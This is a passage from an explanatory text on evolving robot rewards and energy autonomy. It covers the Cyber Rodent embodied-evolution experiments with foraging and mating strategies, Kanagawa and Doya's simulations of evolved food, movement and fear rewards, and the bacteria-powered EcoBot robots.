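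A reporter who visited the laboratory for MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) saw some robots foraging for batteries while another sat still. Doya called it lazy because it would not spend energy to get a reward, and the reporter added that it probably wouldn't last long. But a robot that sits still uses less charge than one that drives around looking for packs, so without a supply of packs the lazy one might have lasted longest.

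## How Cyber Rodents evolved rewards and mating strategies

Uchibe and Doya evolved extra rewards in a group of three physical robots. Stefan Elfwing, who worked with them, made up for the shortage of robots by running many individuals on each one in turn. The largest experiment to use this method ran entirely in simulation. In some of its populations, two ways of dividing time between feeding and mating persisted together.

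### Many individuals in a few robots

Elfwing's method, like Uchibe and Doya's, is a form of embodied evolution. In their review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) note that the robots' controllers change while the robots work, and that all the robots evolve at once in a shared environment. They treat mating as a basic operation, alongside selection and mutation, because a robot's behaviour largely determines whether it meets a partner.

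In an early experiment that Elfwing describes, eight small robots evolved to drive towards a light. They broadcast their genotypes to any robot in range. The more successful ones broadcast more often and were less inclined to accept a genotype from another robot. An electrified floor powered them, so they never had to look for energy, and they did not have to seek out a mate. Elfwing wanted robots that had to find both energy and mates. He also wanted their success to depend on how well they reproduced rather than on a score for an arbitrary task.

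*Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and Christensen, 2011) sets out the full method. Each robot holds a subpopulation of "virtual agents", which take turns controlling its body. The agent in control can mate only with an agent that is controlling another robot. The two exchange genotypes, and each may then produce offspring in its own robot's subpopulation, with a probability that increases with its stored energy. Agents that mate often and with plenty of energy therefore leave the most offspring.

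In the Cyber Rodent work, selection depended entirely on the rules for producing offspring. No program calculated a fitness score for the individuals or passed one between robots, whereas the Lausanne experiment used a scoring formula. Elfwing therefore calls the fitness function implicit. The designers still influenced what would succeed, because they tied the chance of producing offspring to stored energy.

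In simulation, the method performed about as well as evolution with a central program choosing the parents, and better in the early generations. In an earlier version, robots captured more battery packs when a central program selected them by the number they captured, but mated more when they handled selection themselves, because frequent mating also spread their genotypes.

### What ran on real robots

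Evolution ran briefly on physical Cyber Rodents in that earlier version. The individuals did not learn during their lives. Elfwing's group had trained the foraging and mating behaviours in advance, and evolution adjusted only the network that chose between them and set how long to recharge after a capture. After 40 generations in simulation, the group copied the genotypes to three real robots and continued for about 10 more generations. The average number of packs captured rose significantly in all three. This is good evidence that the method can improve real robots, although they began with controllers that already worked.

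The 2011 version was more ambitious because each individual had to learn to forage and mate from scratch. The group evolved the learning settings and extra rewards in simulation, then transferred the best solutions to two Cyber Rodents. The real robots learned both behaviours about as well as the simulated ones, so the evolved rewards also worked with real cameras and wheels. Elfwing described validating the proposed methods on hardware as the main unrealised goal of his thesis. Besides keeping the robots charged, the main obstacle was time.

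In the later mating experiment, individuals lived for up to 288 seconds and each robot hosted 20 of them, so one generation would have taken 96 minutes on real robots. A run of 1,000 generations would have taken about 67 days without a break, and all 70 runs almost 13 years.

### The rewards that evolution could change

The designers fixed the main rewards in advance. A robot earned +1 for capturing a battery pack, +1 for a successful mating and 0 otherwise. Evolution tuned only the shaping rewards, which speed up learning.

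Elfwing used a standard form called potential-based shaping. The program gives each situation a number, its potential Φ, which says how promising the situation is. The robot then earns or loses points as the potential changes:

shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the move, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount from the Sarsa formula. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0.5 when a pack is a metre away and 0.8 when it is half a metre away. Driving closer earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.22. Backing away earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.35, so the robot cannot collect points by driving back and forth. Sitting still in front of the pack earns −0.08, so the robot gains nothing by staying there to look at it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can only affect how quickly a robot finds that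 policy.

Of the 51 genes in the mating experiment, 42 described the shaping rewards, four held learning settings such as the temperature, and five controlled the choice between foraging and mating. Evolution could therefore change how much a robot gained by getting nearer to a battery pack, but it could not remove the point for capturing one. Doya and Taniguchi later wrote in *Toward Evolutionary and Developmental Intelligence* that the project tested whether robots could acquire their own reward functions for survival and reproduction. In these experiments, the shaping rewards were the only rewards that evolved.

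The main rewards were also fixed at one point for each capture, whether the battery was full or nearly empty, and one point for each mating, whether or not it produced offspring.

Shaping was especially useful for mating, which is hard to learn because the partner is moving and learning too. In the group's first attempt, robots learned to mate better when the program had them repeat each action for several steps, which made them more predictable to each other. Elfwing later found this unnecessary after switching to Sarsa and giving the program a more detailed description of the robot's situation.

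Good shaping rewards seem to have made λ less important. This part of the learning rule controls how far back a reward affects the robot's estimates for its earlier moves. In 20 simulated runs of the 2011 version, individuals that mated more tended to have a lower λ. Elfwing argues that a robot with well-tuned shaping rewards gets useful feedback at each move, so it has less need to carry the final reward back to earlier moves.

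### A pack or a partner

In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) used the method to see whether robots with identical bodies and no built-in mating preferences could evolve more than one mating strategy. Animals of one species sometimes have two or more distinct ways of getting a mate, although natural selection might be expected to leave only the best one.

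Four simulated Cyber Rodents shared an arena 2.5 metres square with 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 battery packs. Whenever a robot captured a pack, the pack reappeared at a random place, so the number of packs stayed the same. Evolution ran 10 times at each of the seven densities, for 1,000 generations per run.

Each robot hosted 20 individuals, for a total population of 80. An individual controlled its robot for three shifts of 400 steps, with a random set of companions in each, so a full life lasted 1,200 steps. Both the robot and its battery were simulated. An individual started with 400 units of energy out of a maximum of 500, lost one unit per step, gained 100 from each pack it captured, and died if its energy reached zero. It would therefore die at the end of its first shift if it captured no packs, and it needed at least eight to live for all 1,200 steps.

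To mate, two robots had to face each other at close range, because their infrared ports pointed forwards. Each partner then produced offspring with a probability equal to its energy divided by 500, so a robot with 250 units had a 50 per cent chance. Each success added two offspring to that robot's subpopulation. At the end of each generation, the program drew 20 of the subpopulation's offspring at random to form its next generation. After mating, a robot could not try again until it had captured a battery pack or 20 steps had passed.

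Each robot could use its camera to distinguish another robot's red face from its green tail-lamp. A robot that saw a face could try to mate at once. If it saw a tail-lamp, the possible partner was facing away, and the robot could either wait for it to turn round or go and find a battery pack.

A small neural network made this choice at every step. It had five inputs, and each had an evolved weight. If the weighted total was above zero, the robot switched to its mating behaviour, and otherwise it foraged. The inputs for packs, tail-lamps and faces ranged from 0 to 1, with higher values for closer objects, and were −1 when the object was out of sight. Here is an example with invented weights, for a robot that can see a pack and a tail-lamp but no face:

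| Input | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stored energy | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Closeness of pack | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Closeness of tail-lamp | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Closeness of face | −1 | 4 | −4.0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.2** |

The total is above zero, so the robot waits. If its energy were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the total would be −0.2 and it would go for the pack. The energy at which the robot switches is

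E = −(w₁ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ − w₅) / w₂

where w₁ to w₅ are the weights in the order of the table, and x₃ and x₄ are the closeness of the pack and the tail-lamp. In the example, this threshold is 0.5, or half a full battery.

Changing one weight can change the strategy. With a face weight of 7 instead of 4, the robot in the example would go for the pack even with a full battery. It would still mate if it saw a face, because the large weight would then favour mating.

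The network selected only which behaviour to use, and the robot had to learn how to carry it out. The foraging program received the angle and distance of the nearest battery pack but not the robot's energy level. A low battery could therefore make a robot forage more often but not change how it approached a pack.

### Foragers and trackers

By the end of the runs, almost all the individuals went for a pack if that was all they could see, and tried to mate if they could see only another robot's face. Their behavior differed when a pack and a tail-lamp were both in view. Foragers went for the pack. If their energy was above a threshold, trackers kept the tail-lamp in view and waited for the other robot to turn round.

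Elfwing and Doya calculated each individual's threshold for 676 combinations of distances to the pack and the tail-lamp, and averaged the results. An average of 1, the maximum, meant that the individual never waited. Of the 70 populations, they classed 33 as foragers, 28 as trackers and 9 as mixed. They counted a population as foragers if its median threshold was above 0.98, however much the individuals varied. A mixed population with a majority of foragers would also have met this criterion, so more than nine populations may have been mixed.

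Robots with more packs around them had more energy when they mated, and so left more offspring, but they were not detectably more likely to become trackers. The lack of an effect on strategy is surprising, since robots would seem better able to wait when food is plentiful. But the experiment had only 10 runs at each density, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The clearest mixed population came from an arena with four packs, the lowest density. Its two types divided their time very differently:

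| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median threshold for waiting | 1 | 0.40 |
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Share of life spent waiting | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average energy when mating | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The trackers waited for about 62 seconds of a 288-second life, yet they had only slightly less energy than the foragers when they mated. One likely reason is that they waited only when they already had a fair amount of charge.

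Both averages are close to the 400 units each individual started with, so even where packs were scarcest, a typical mating robot was far from running out of energy. Late in evolution, a few individuals captured nothing, usually because they got stuck in a corner and didn't learn how to leave it. But among robots that could forage, stored energy probably affected evolution more by changing their chance of having offspring than by causing deaths.

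### Why neither type took over

Two types can persist together if each does better when it is rare. To find out whether this was true of foragers and trackers, Elfwing and Doya took genotypes from the last generation of the four-pack population, mixed them in fixed proportions and ran each mixture 100 times. They calculated an individual's average number of offspring as

F = M(E_own + E_other)

where M is the number of matings, E_own is the individual's average energy when it mated, and E_other is its partners' average energy, both as fractions of a full battery. The partner's energy counts because the partner may also produce offspring from the exchange. Each success makes two offspring, and the formula in effect credits one to each parent.

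In a population of only foragers, each robot mated about 10 times, which gives 10 × (0.81 + 0.81), or about 16 offspring. In a population of only trackers, each mated about 13 times, which gives 13 × (0.77 + 0.77), or about 20. Both results match the simulations. The trackers had more offspring because mating 30 per cent more often easily made up for having slightly less energy.

Foragers survived, even though trackers do much better, because a forager among trackers mates far more often than a forager among foragers. If a quarter of the population are foragers, the average partner has an energy of 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.77, or 0.78. A forager then gains 0.81 + 0.78 = 1.59 offspring per mating, and a tracker gains 0.77 + 0.78 = 1.55. The forager therefore does as well as a tracker if it mates about 97.5 per cent as often.

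Elfwing and Doya found that foragers did better relative to trackers when foragers were rare. Foragers mated 88 per cent as often as trackers when trackers made up an eighth of the population, and 102 per cent as often when trackers made up seven eighths. The two types had equal numbers of offspring when foragers made up around 25 per cent of the population.

The population had not settled at that proportion. Its last generation contained 10 foragers and 70 trackers, so foragers made up 12.5 per cent. On the reported averages, foragers at that level would have had nearly 5 per cent more offspring than trackers, enough to raise their share to about 13 per cent in the next generation. In a population of 80, that is a gain of less than half an individual, which chance could easily outweigh. Elfwing and Doya noted that selection was weak when foragers made up between an eighth and a quarter of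 the population.

The last generation also had two kinds of trackers. The 46 strong trackers usually waited and had a median threshold of about 0.22, while the 24 weak trackers had a median of about 0.48. Elfwing and Doya tested mixtures of all three types and calculated how the proportions would change. None of the three died out if each began with at least an eighth of the population. They found two approximate balance points, both with 25 per cent foragers. Strong trackers made up 50 per cent of the population at one point and 25 per cent at the other.

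These tests compared only types that had already evolved, so they don't rule out a new strategy that could displace all of those types. The theory behind such balance points also assumes an infinite population. Fogel and colleagues had found that small simulated populations could end up far from the predicted balance, though Ficici and Pollack attributed this to the selection methods Fogel's group used. Elfwing and Doya were encouraged that a stable mixture appeared among only 80 individuals, even though individuals with the same genotype had widely varying results.

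The mixture also depended on how the designers had arranged the genotype. The five genes for the mating strategy were together at the start of the genotype. Crossover happened in only 10 per cent of cases and cut the genotype at a single point. Only four of the 50 possible cuts would separate those five genes, so the chance that an offspring had a strategy from both parents was 0.1 × 4/50, or 0.8 per cent. Elfwing and Doya acknowledged that more frequent mixing could have prevented two separate types from evolving. Bredeche and colleagues likewise report that, in embodied evolution, populations with distinct genetic types need very specific conditions to evolve.

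### Whether mixed populations did better

*Look Who's Evolving Now*, OIST's own account of the study, concluded that having both strategies in certain proportions gave the robots the best chance of proliferating. Some evidence supports this. Elfwing and Doya picked out the population with the most offspring at each of the seven densities, and four of those seven were mixed, compared with only 9 of all 70 populations.

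Mixing types did little or nothing to raise the average number of offspring in the controlled mixtures. Strong trackers alone averaged 19.7 offspring, and the best mixture, with one forager to seven strong trackers, averaged 19.9. At the two balance points with all three types, the averages were 19.1 and 19.3, slightly below that of strong trackers alone. A mixture is stable when no type can gain by becoming more common, and it need not be the mixture that produces the most offspring.

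Other factors, such as better shaping rewards for mating, may have helped the successful populations. Across all 70 runs, populations that needed fewer steps per mating tended to have more offspring (a correlation of −0.84). Each step saved, or 0.24 seconds, went with about one extra offspring per individual. Efficient mating would have helped both foragers and trackers.

### Foragers as free-riders

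Elfwing and Doya called the foragers parasitic and described their strategy as cheating. A forager keeps collecting battery packs while nearby trackers adjust their positions and wait for it to turn round, so it mates without spending time waiting. This doesn't work among other foragers, because none of them wait and two robots meet face to face only by chance.

Foragers relied on trackers for some of their matings. As the share of trackers rose from zero to seven eighths, a forager's matings increased from 10 to almost 13. Trackers benefited much less from other trackers, going from about 12 matings when trackers were rare to 13 when there were no foragers.

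The foragers did little damage, however. A population in which a quarter were foragers had almost as many offspring as one made up only of trackers. In hermaphrodite animals, where each individual can act as male or female, cheating usually means taking the male role to avoid the burden of producing offspring. Mating placed the same burden on both robots, so the foragers avoided only the burden of waiting.

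Doya and Taniguchi later wrote that foragers mate only when fully charged, while trackers mate often even when their charge is low. This does not match the 2014 results, in which foragers mated whenever they saw only a face, at an average energy of 0.81. Doya and Taniguchi may have confused mating with waiting. A forager's threshold of 1 meant that it would not wait for a partner to turn round, but it could still mate with one that was already facing it.

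Elfwing and Doya suggested that such a split might come before the evolution of separate sexes. They compared their results with an experiment by Rold and colleagues, who had evolved robots that were male or female from the start. The females could not reproduce for a fixed time after each mating, while the males always could. The males ate whatever they found while looking for females, much like foragers, and the fertile females tended to wait for males, much like trackers. Elfwing and Doya proposed an experiment in which only one partner would bear the main burden of producing offspring, to see whether male and female roles would evolve from a population of hermaphrodites.

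## Simulations in which hunger decides birth and death

In the Cyber Rodent experiments, evolution could add shaping rewards but could not change the main reward for capturing a battery pack. Doya's group later used simulations without robots to study whether the reward for food could itself evolve. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) gave simulated individuals, or agents, random initial rewards. The agents' energy determined how long they lived and how many children they had.

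### Energy, death and birth

The agents were circles in a flat, walled arena. Each moved by pushing with the left and right sides of its body, and had distance sensors that distinguished food, walls and other agents. An agent ate by touching food with its front, which added one unit of energy. Every step used 0.001 units, plus 0.00002 × |a|, where |a| is the combined strength of the two pushes.

This energy was a simulated battery with an unusual rule. An agent with none left did not die at once, but became more likely to die. Its chance of dying in any one step was

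h(t, e) = κ_h / (1 + α_e exp(β_e e)) + α_t exp(β_t t)

where e is the agent's energy and t is its age in steps. The first term is the danger from hunger. κ_h, set at 0.01, is the most it can reach, α_e sets its size at zero energy, and β_e, set at 0.2, controls how steeply it falls as energy rises. The second term is the danger from old age. It starts at α_t, or 0.0000002, and grows at a rate set by β_t, or 0.000004, so at a million steps it is about 55 times as large as at birth.

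The chance of having a child in any one step was

b(e) = κ_b / (1 + exp(−β_b e))

where κ_b, set at 0.0004, is the highest possible chance and β_b, set at 0.1, controls how quickly the chance rises with energy.

Kanagawa and Doya left out the minus sign in 2024, which would make well-fed agents less fertile, the opposite of what they describe. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, include it. In 2024 they also listed α_e as 0.02, which would give an agent with 20 units of energy only about 200 steps to live. Their 2025 version of the hunger term is equivalent to an α_e of 50, which fits the reported lifetimes far better. (The 2025 formula also multiplies the two dangers instead of adding them, but both would then be negligible for millions of steps.) With α_e at 50 and the two terms added, a young agent's chances are:

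| Energy | Chance of dying per step | Chance of a child per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 259,000 | 1 in 2,800 |

Going from 0 to 20 units cuts the chance of death by a factor of more than 50 but less than doubles the chance of having a child. Eating therefore helped an agent leave descendants mainly by keeping it alive. In Elfwing and Doya's mating experiment, by contrast, stored energy probably mattered more for its effect on the chance of offspring.

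Agents reproduced without a partner. The parent gave 40 per cent of its energy to its child, which appeared nearby if there was room. The child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but nothing its parent had learned.

### How often an agent had to eat

Kanagawa and Doya estimated that an agent used 0.002 to 0.003 units per step, and concluded that it had to eat at least once in 500 or 1,000 steps. At those rates, however, one unit lasts only 333 to 500 steps, which gives a tighter limit. A piece of food could last 1,000 steps only if the agent never moved.

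An agent pushing as hard as possible had to eat even more often. Each push was limited to 80, so |a| could reach √(80² + 80²), or about 113. Moving then used 0.0023 units per step, bringing the total to 0.0033, so one piece of food lasted about 300 steps.

The experimenters chose these costs so that the population would survive. In ten test runs of about a million steps, no population died out. When they raised the fixed cost from 0.001 to 0.0015, three of the ten died out, and at 0.002 nine did. Doubling the cost of movement wiped out all ten.

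### The rewards that evolved

At each step, an agent received the reward

r = w_food n + 0.01 w_act |a|

where n is the number of pieces of food it had just eaten. The two weights, w_food and w_act, were the inherited part. Each could be anything from −10 to 10, so evolution could make eating pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and the same for movement. The factor of 0.01 made up for the fact that an agent could earn the movement reward at every step but the food reward only now and then.

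The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, which updated each agent's controller every 1,024 steps. The controller received the agent's energy level, so a hungry agent could learn to behave differently from a full one. However, the reward did not depend on energy, so a piece of food gave a starving agent the same reward as a full one.

Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and continued for about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. The population usually stayed between 130 and 150. In all five runs, almost all of the last 5,000 agents had a positive food weight, usually above 4. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two.

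The last 5,000 agents in each run were relatives, so the experiment is closer to five observations than to 25,000. If the food weight had drifted, with either sign equally likely, the chance of it being positive in all five runs would have been 1 in 32. That is fairly good evidence of selection, and the results with scarcer and more plentiful food add to it. The evidence about movement is weaker, because chance could easily split five runs three to two. But drift would not explain why the negative weights stayed small while the positive ones grew large.

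### Why a reward for wasteful movement could survive

Kanagawa and Doya guessed that selection kept the reward for hard pushing, despite the energy pushing uses, because the reward helps newborns. A newborn's controller is random, and its food weight gives it nothing to learn from until it happens to eat. The reward for pushing encourages it to move from the start, which makes it more likely to run into food.

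The reported lifetimes make this plausible. The average agent lived for 6,310 steps, long enough for only about six updates to its controller. An agent that spent half of those updates learning that food was worth eating would have had little time left to benefit.

Restlessness also needed to bring in only a little extra food to make up for the energy it used. Pushing at full strength used an extra 0.0023 units of energy per step, so one piece of food was enough for about 440 steps of it. Selection in the simulation depended on births and deaths, not on how much reward an agent collected. A reward for wasteful behavior could therefore persist if the agents that had it found enough extra food.

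The drawback appears once an agent knows how to forage. Suppose for simplicity that full strength counts as 1 in the reward formula and both weights are 5. An agent that moves at full strength for 400 steps earns 0.01 × 5 × 400, or 20 points, while a piece of food earns it only 5, so it can collect plenty of reward while rushing past food. With a movement weight of −0.5, the agent would lose 2 points over the same 400 steps, so it would still gain by going to food but would lose points if it kept racing around after eating.

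Kanagawa and Doya suggested letting rewards change as an agent grows up. Switching off the movement reward after an agent's first few thousand steps would test this directly. If their guess is right, the change should help adults without harming newborns.

### Too much food and the wrong food

Kanagawa and Doya also tried arenas of different sizes with the same rules for replacing food. In an arena with three quarters of the original area, agents ate 4.5 times as much per step and lived 19 times as long, an average of 120,668 steps. Their food weights stayed only slightly positive, and their movement weights showed no clear trend. When the food was concentrated in the middle of the original arena, agents lived for an average of 74,318 steps and almost nothing evolved.

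The researchers concluded that plentiful food weakened selection and could stop evolution. It probably did weaken selection, but agents also lived longer, so each run had fewer generations. Based on the reported averages, a population of 140 in the original arena would go through about 227,000 agents in a run, while even a population of 200 in the small arena would go through only about 17,000, with far fewer births and therefore far fewer mutations. Comparing the arenas after the same number of generations would show how much of the effect came from weaker selection.

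The position of the food mattered as well as the amount. In another experiment, the cluster of food moved to the next corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 pieces. The agents lived about as long and ate about as much as in the original arena, but the movement weight was now mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya argued that learning matters more when food moves, and that this favours rewards that encourage saving energy.

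Two further experiments added a second kind of food with its own evolving weight. The poorer food gave only 0.2 units of energy. Its weight ranged from negative to positive, even though eating it always helped a little. A negative weight may have kept agents looking for the better food.

Poisonous food took energy away, yet its weight became positive in most runs. The researchers give the loss as 0.4 units in one place and 0.6 in another, but either figure is small compared with the gain from normal food. The arena held up to 120 pieces of normal food and 40 of poison. An agent that ate both in that proportion would gain 3 units from three normal pieces and lose at most 0.6 from one poisonous piece, a net gain of at least 2.4 units. Selection against a preference for poison would therefore have been weak.

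### Prey, predators and a reward called fear

In the 2025 study, the agents could also become food. Kanagawa and Doya put up to 450 prey and 50 predators in one arena. Prey ate food on the ground, and a predator that caught a prey took 60 per cent of the prey's energy. An agent died if its energy fell below zero, and could also die by chance, as before. Predators used energy faster than prey and needed far more of it to reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya report that reproduction required 20 to 30 units for prey and 240 to 260 for predators, but the constants they list would put the midpoints at 100 and 1,000.

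The reward function had two new terms:

r = w_food n + 0.01 w_act |a| + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_predator s_predator

Here s_prey and s_predator measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in sight to 1 for touching. Kanagawa and Doya called a prey's reward fear-like if w_predator was negative, because seeing a predator then lowered the prey's reward. They called a positive weight on the agent's own species a social reward. Both species evolved and learned from scratch in each lifetime.

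In five runs of 10.24 million steps, the food weight rose almost to its maximum of 10 in both species. Prey evolved a positive movement weight and predators a negative one. The prey's social weight also approached its maximum, and many prey moved in groups. Some prey had a fear-like weight for predators, but more had a positive one and were attracted to them. These prey tended to follow a predator from behind, where it could not see them.

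Kanagawa and Doya traced the family trees and found that fear-like weights almost always appeared in lines that already had a social reward. They suggested that grouping protected the prey and helped newborns to learn. Prey with a high social weight were indeed less likely to be eaten, but predators caught only 1 per cent of the prey in this setting, so any large advantage of grouping probably came from something else, such as finding food.

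The result also depended on the predators. The researchers varied the width of a predator's mouth, the part of its front that could catch prey:

| Setting | Average number of prey | Fear-like weight in prey | Social weight in prey |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Small mouth (40°) | 308 | in a minority | rarely positive |
| Medium mouth (60°) | 276 | in a minority | mostly positive |
| Large mouth (80°) | 263 | in most | mostly positive |
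| Predators that did not evolve | 319 | in most | rarely positive |

Fear became more common among prey when predators hunted better, but also when the predators did not evolve and were the worst hunters. The reward weights of these predators stayed near zero, and they never learned to hunt well. Kanagawa and Doya argued that prey could easily avoid them, so a simple aversion worked without any grouping. With small-mouthed predators, they report that even the prey's reward weight for food became negative. They explain this by the advantage of staying in uncrowded places, where a newborn is more likely to find room. That could explain why prey would dislike each other, but it hardly explains the negative weight for food.

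In the last experiment, fixed pitfalls replaced the predators. An agent that touched one lost so much energy that it often died immediately, and more than 80 per cent of all deaths happened this way. Even so, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. Most of the population crowded into the safe areas, so uneaten food piled up around the pitfalls. Agents drawn to the pitfalls left more offspring because the survivors ate well enough to make up for the deaths.

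### Where the drive to eat came from

The agents learned to eat because eating earned reward, not because they needed energy. Eating earned reward because ancestors with a positive food weight had left more descendants. The reward formula had no term for staying alive. The need for energy affected the population through selection, as lines of agents whose rewards led them to eat too little died out.

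Hamidi and Deacon (2026) write in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that rewards are usually attributed to an engineer in artificial intelligence and to evolution in biology. Some theories derive reward from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within safe limits, but they still rely on evolution to explain those limits. Hamidi and Deacon add that evolution requires things that can already copy themselves, and that this ability also needs explaining. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, the program did the copying.

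The experimenters also decided what an agent could find rewarding. Their formula counted pieces of food, and evolution set the sign and size of the food weight. Evolution still had a larger role here than in the Cyber Rodent experiments. The more recent *Habitats* (2026) lets the form of the reward evolve too. Each individual has a reward function written as a short Python program. Evolution changes the program, and a new controller then learns from it.

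In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) proposes removing the food reward. Food would raise an agent's energy but earn it no reward, while low energy would make its movements weaker and less predictable. The experiment, which Belikov has not yet run, would test whether agents rewarded for other things, such as exploring or controlling their surroundings, still keep themselves fed.

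These simulations do not show that a physical robot could evolve a drive to recharge. In the 2024 study, an agent with no energy could still push at full strength, with about a 1 in 5,100 chance of dying at each step, whereas a robot with a flat battery stops. Agents gained energy as soon as they touched food, with no battery pack to grip and no risk of a faulty contact. The simulation also supplied a body for each newborn. If a step took 0.24 seconds, as in the Cyber Rodent mating simulations, 10 million steps would take only about 28 days, but the experiment would need well over a hundred robots running at once, and someone would have to supply a working robot for each of roughly 200,000 births.

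## EcoBot-I and EcoBot-II: robots powered by bacteria

The EcoBots got all their electricity from bacteria digesting food on board, so unlike the agents in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, they could not move when they had no energy. Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish and John Greenman built the first two in the early 2000s at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Ian Horsfield joined them for the second. Neither robot had a battery, a power cable or a solar panel.

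### How bacteria produce a current

A microbial fuel cell draws electric current from bacteria as they break down organic matter. Bacteria, like animals, get energy by stripping electrons from their food and passing them on to something else, which is often oxygen. A fuel cell keeps oxygen away from the bacteria, so some of the electrons go to an electrode instead. It works in five steps:

1. The bacteria live in liquid in an oxygen-free chamber. As they digest food, they release electrons, hydrogen ions and carbon dioxide. If they break down glucose completely, the reaction is C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6H₂O → 6CO₂ + 24H⁺ + 24e⁻.
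2. The electrons reach the anode, a carbon electrode in the same chamber. Some bacteria grow on the anode and pass electrons to it directly. Others need a mediator, a dissolved chemical that picks up electrons from the bacteria and gives them up at the anode.
3. The electrons flow along a wire to a second electrode, the cathode. On the way they can drive a motor or charge a capacitor.
4. The hydrogen ions reach the cathode by another route, through a membrane that separates the two halves of the cell.
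5. At the cathode, another substance takes up the electrons, which keeps the current flowing.

The bacteria use most of the food's energy to keep themselves alive, and the electrode gets only a small part of it.

The choice of substance at the cathode matters a great deal for a robot. Early cells used ferricyanide, a dissolved iron compound that takes up electrons readily but runs out. Hydrogen ions also build up in the liquid and make it acidic, which eventually harms the whole cell. Somebody then has to replace the liquid, and a robot in a field would not find any more. If the cathode is open to the air, oxygen can do the same job:

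O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻ → 2H₂O

The air never runs out of oxygen, which reacts with the hydrogen ions and uses them up. The electrode only has to stay damp, because the ions cannot reach the oxygen through a dry one.

In *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006), Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues compared the two cathodes on the bench for 27 days. The ferricyanide cells produced about twice as much power at first. After a week their output fell, while the oxygen cells' output rose and then held steady. The oxygen cells were also lighter, at 78 grams each instead of 105.

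### A sugar-fed train and a slug catcher

Stuart Wilkinson, a roboticist at the University of South Florida, built the first robot to run on bacteria. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land*, he got the idea in 1996 when a student mentioned that bottles of home-brewed beer had exploded. Wilkinson first considered using gas from yeast to turn a robot's wheels. But gas pressure could not power a computer or a radio, so he turned to microbial fuel cells.

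He called robots with stomachs "gastrobots" and named his own Gastronome. It was a train about a metre long with 12 wheels, and its *E. coli* bacteria ate refined sugar (MIT Technology Review, 2001). The bacteria charged batteries, which drove the motor. *EcoBot I*, a web page by the Bristol team's Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab, says that Gastronome charged for 18 hours and then ran along fixed tracks for 15 minutes, so it was moving about 1.4 per cent of the time.

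The Bristol laboratory began with SlugBot, a robot meant to hunt slugs. It would search a wheat field at night, pick up slugs with a 1.5-metre arm and carry them to a digester that several robots could share. Microbes there would turn the slugs into methane, which a fuel cell would use to generate electricity for the robots. SlugBot would have had to find enough slugs and return to recharge before its battery ran out. David McFarland, whose work on the basic cycle applies directly to such a robot, was on the team.

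The robot never got that far. It could find slugs by shining a red light, which made them look bright against dark leaves. Stones looked bright too, so the program drew a square around each bright patch and measured how much of the square the patch filled. A slug is long and thin, so it fills less of the square than a stone. But according to the Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, by May 2001 the prototype could only "almost collect" a plastic slug and had no way to navigate home. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, by contrast, says that the arm caught slugs well, but reports that the methane system would never have produced enough energy.

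The team then put the digester on the robot. The robot had to carry the digester everywhere, but it no longer had to return to a base, so it could in principle go anywhere that had food.

### EcoBot-I

EcoBot-I was a disc 22 centimetres across that weighed 960 grams and drove towards light. It had eight fuel cells containing *E. coli*, which the researchers fed refined sugar. A dye called methylene blue was the mediator, and the cathodes used ferricyanide.

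The cells could not power the motors directly, so they charged six capacitors, which store a small amount of energy and can release it quickly. A circuit connected the capacitors to the motors when their voltage reached 2.83 volts and disconnected them when it fell to 1.93 volts, after which charging began again. The energy in a capacitor varies with the square of its voltage, so each discharge used 1 − (1.93/2.83)², or a little over half, of the stored energy.

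EcoBot-I charged for about 30 seconds, then drove in a burst of about two seconds. It covered 80 centimetres in 20 minutes. At its driving speed of 1.7 centimetres per second, it must have been moving for about 47 seconds, or 4 per cent of the time. Ieropoulos and colleagues put its efficiency at around 1.56 per cent and called it the first robot to run directly and entirely on bacteria.

EcoBot-I depended on the laboratory for almost everything else. The sugar was refined, and neither the dye nor the ferricyanide would have been available outdoors. The Engineer reports that the robot's by-products eventually poisoned it.

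### EcoBot-II

The team introduced EcoBot-II in 2004. It had eight fuel cells in pockets around the rim, with their cathodes open to the air. The body, motors and electronics weighed 140 grams, and the cells brought the total to 780 grams, so the cells made up about four fifths of the robot's weight.

A single cell typically produced 20 microwatts at 0.35 volts. That voltage was too low for the electronics, so the team wired the cells in series to add their voltages.

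The bacteria came from sludge at a sewage works. Sludge contains many species, some of which live on the waste of others, so the mixture can digest many kinds of food. Some of its bacteria also produce chemicals such as sulphide that carry electrons to the anode, so EcoBot-II needed no dye.

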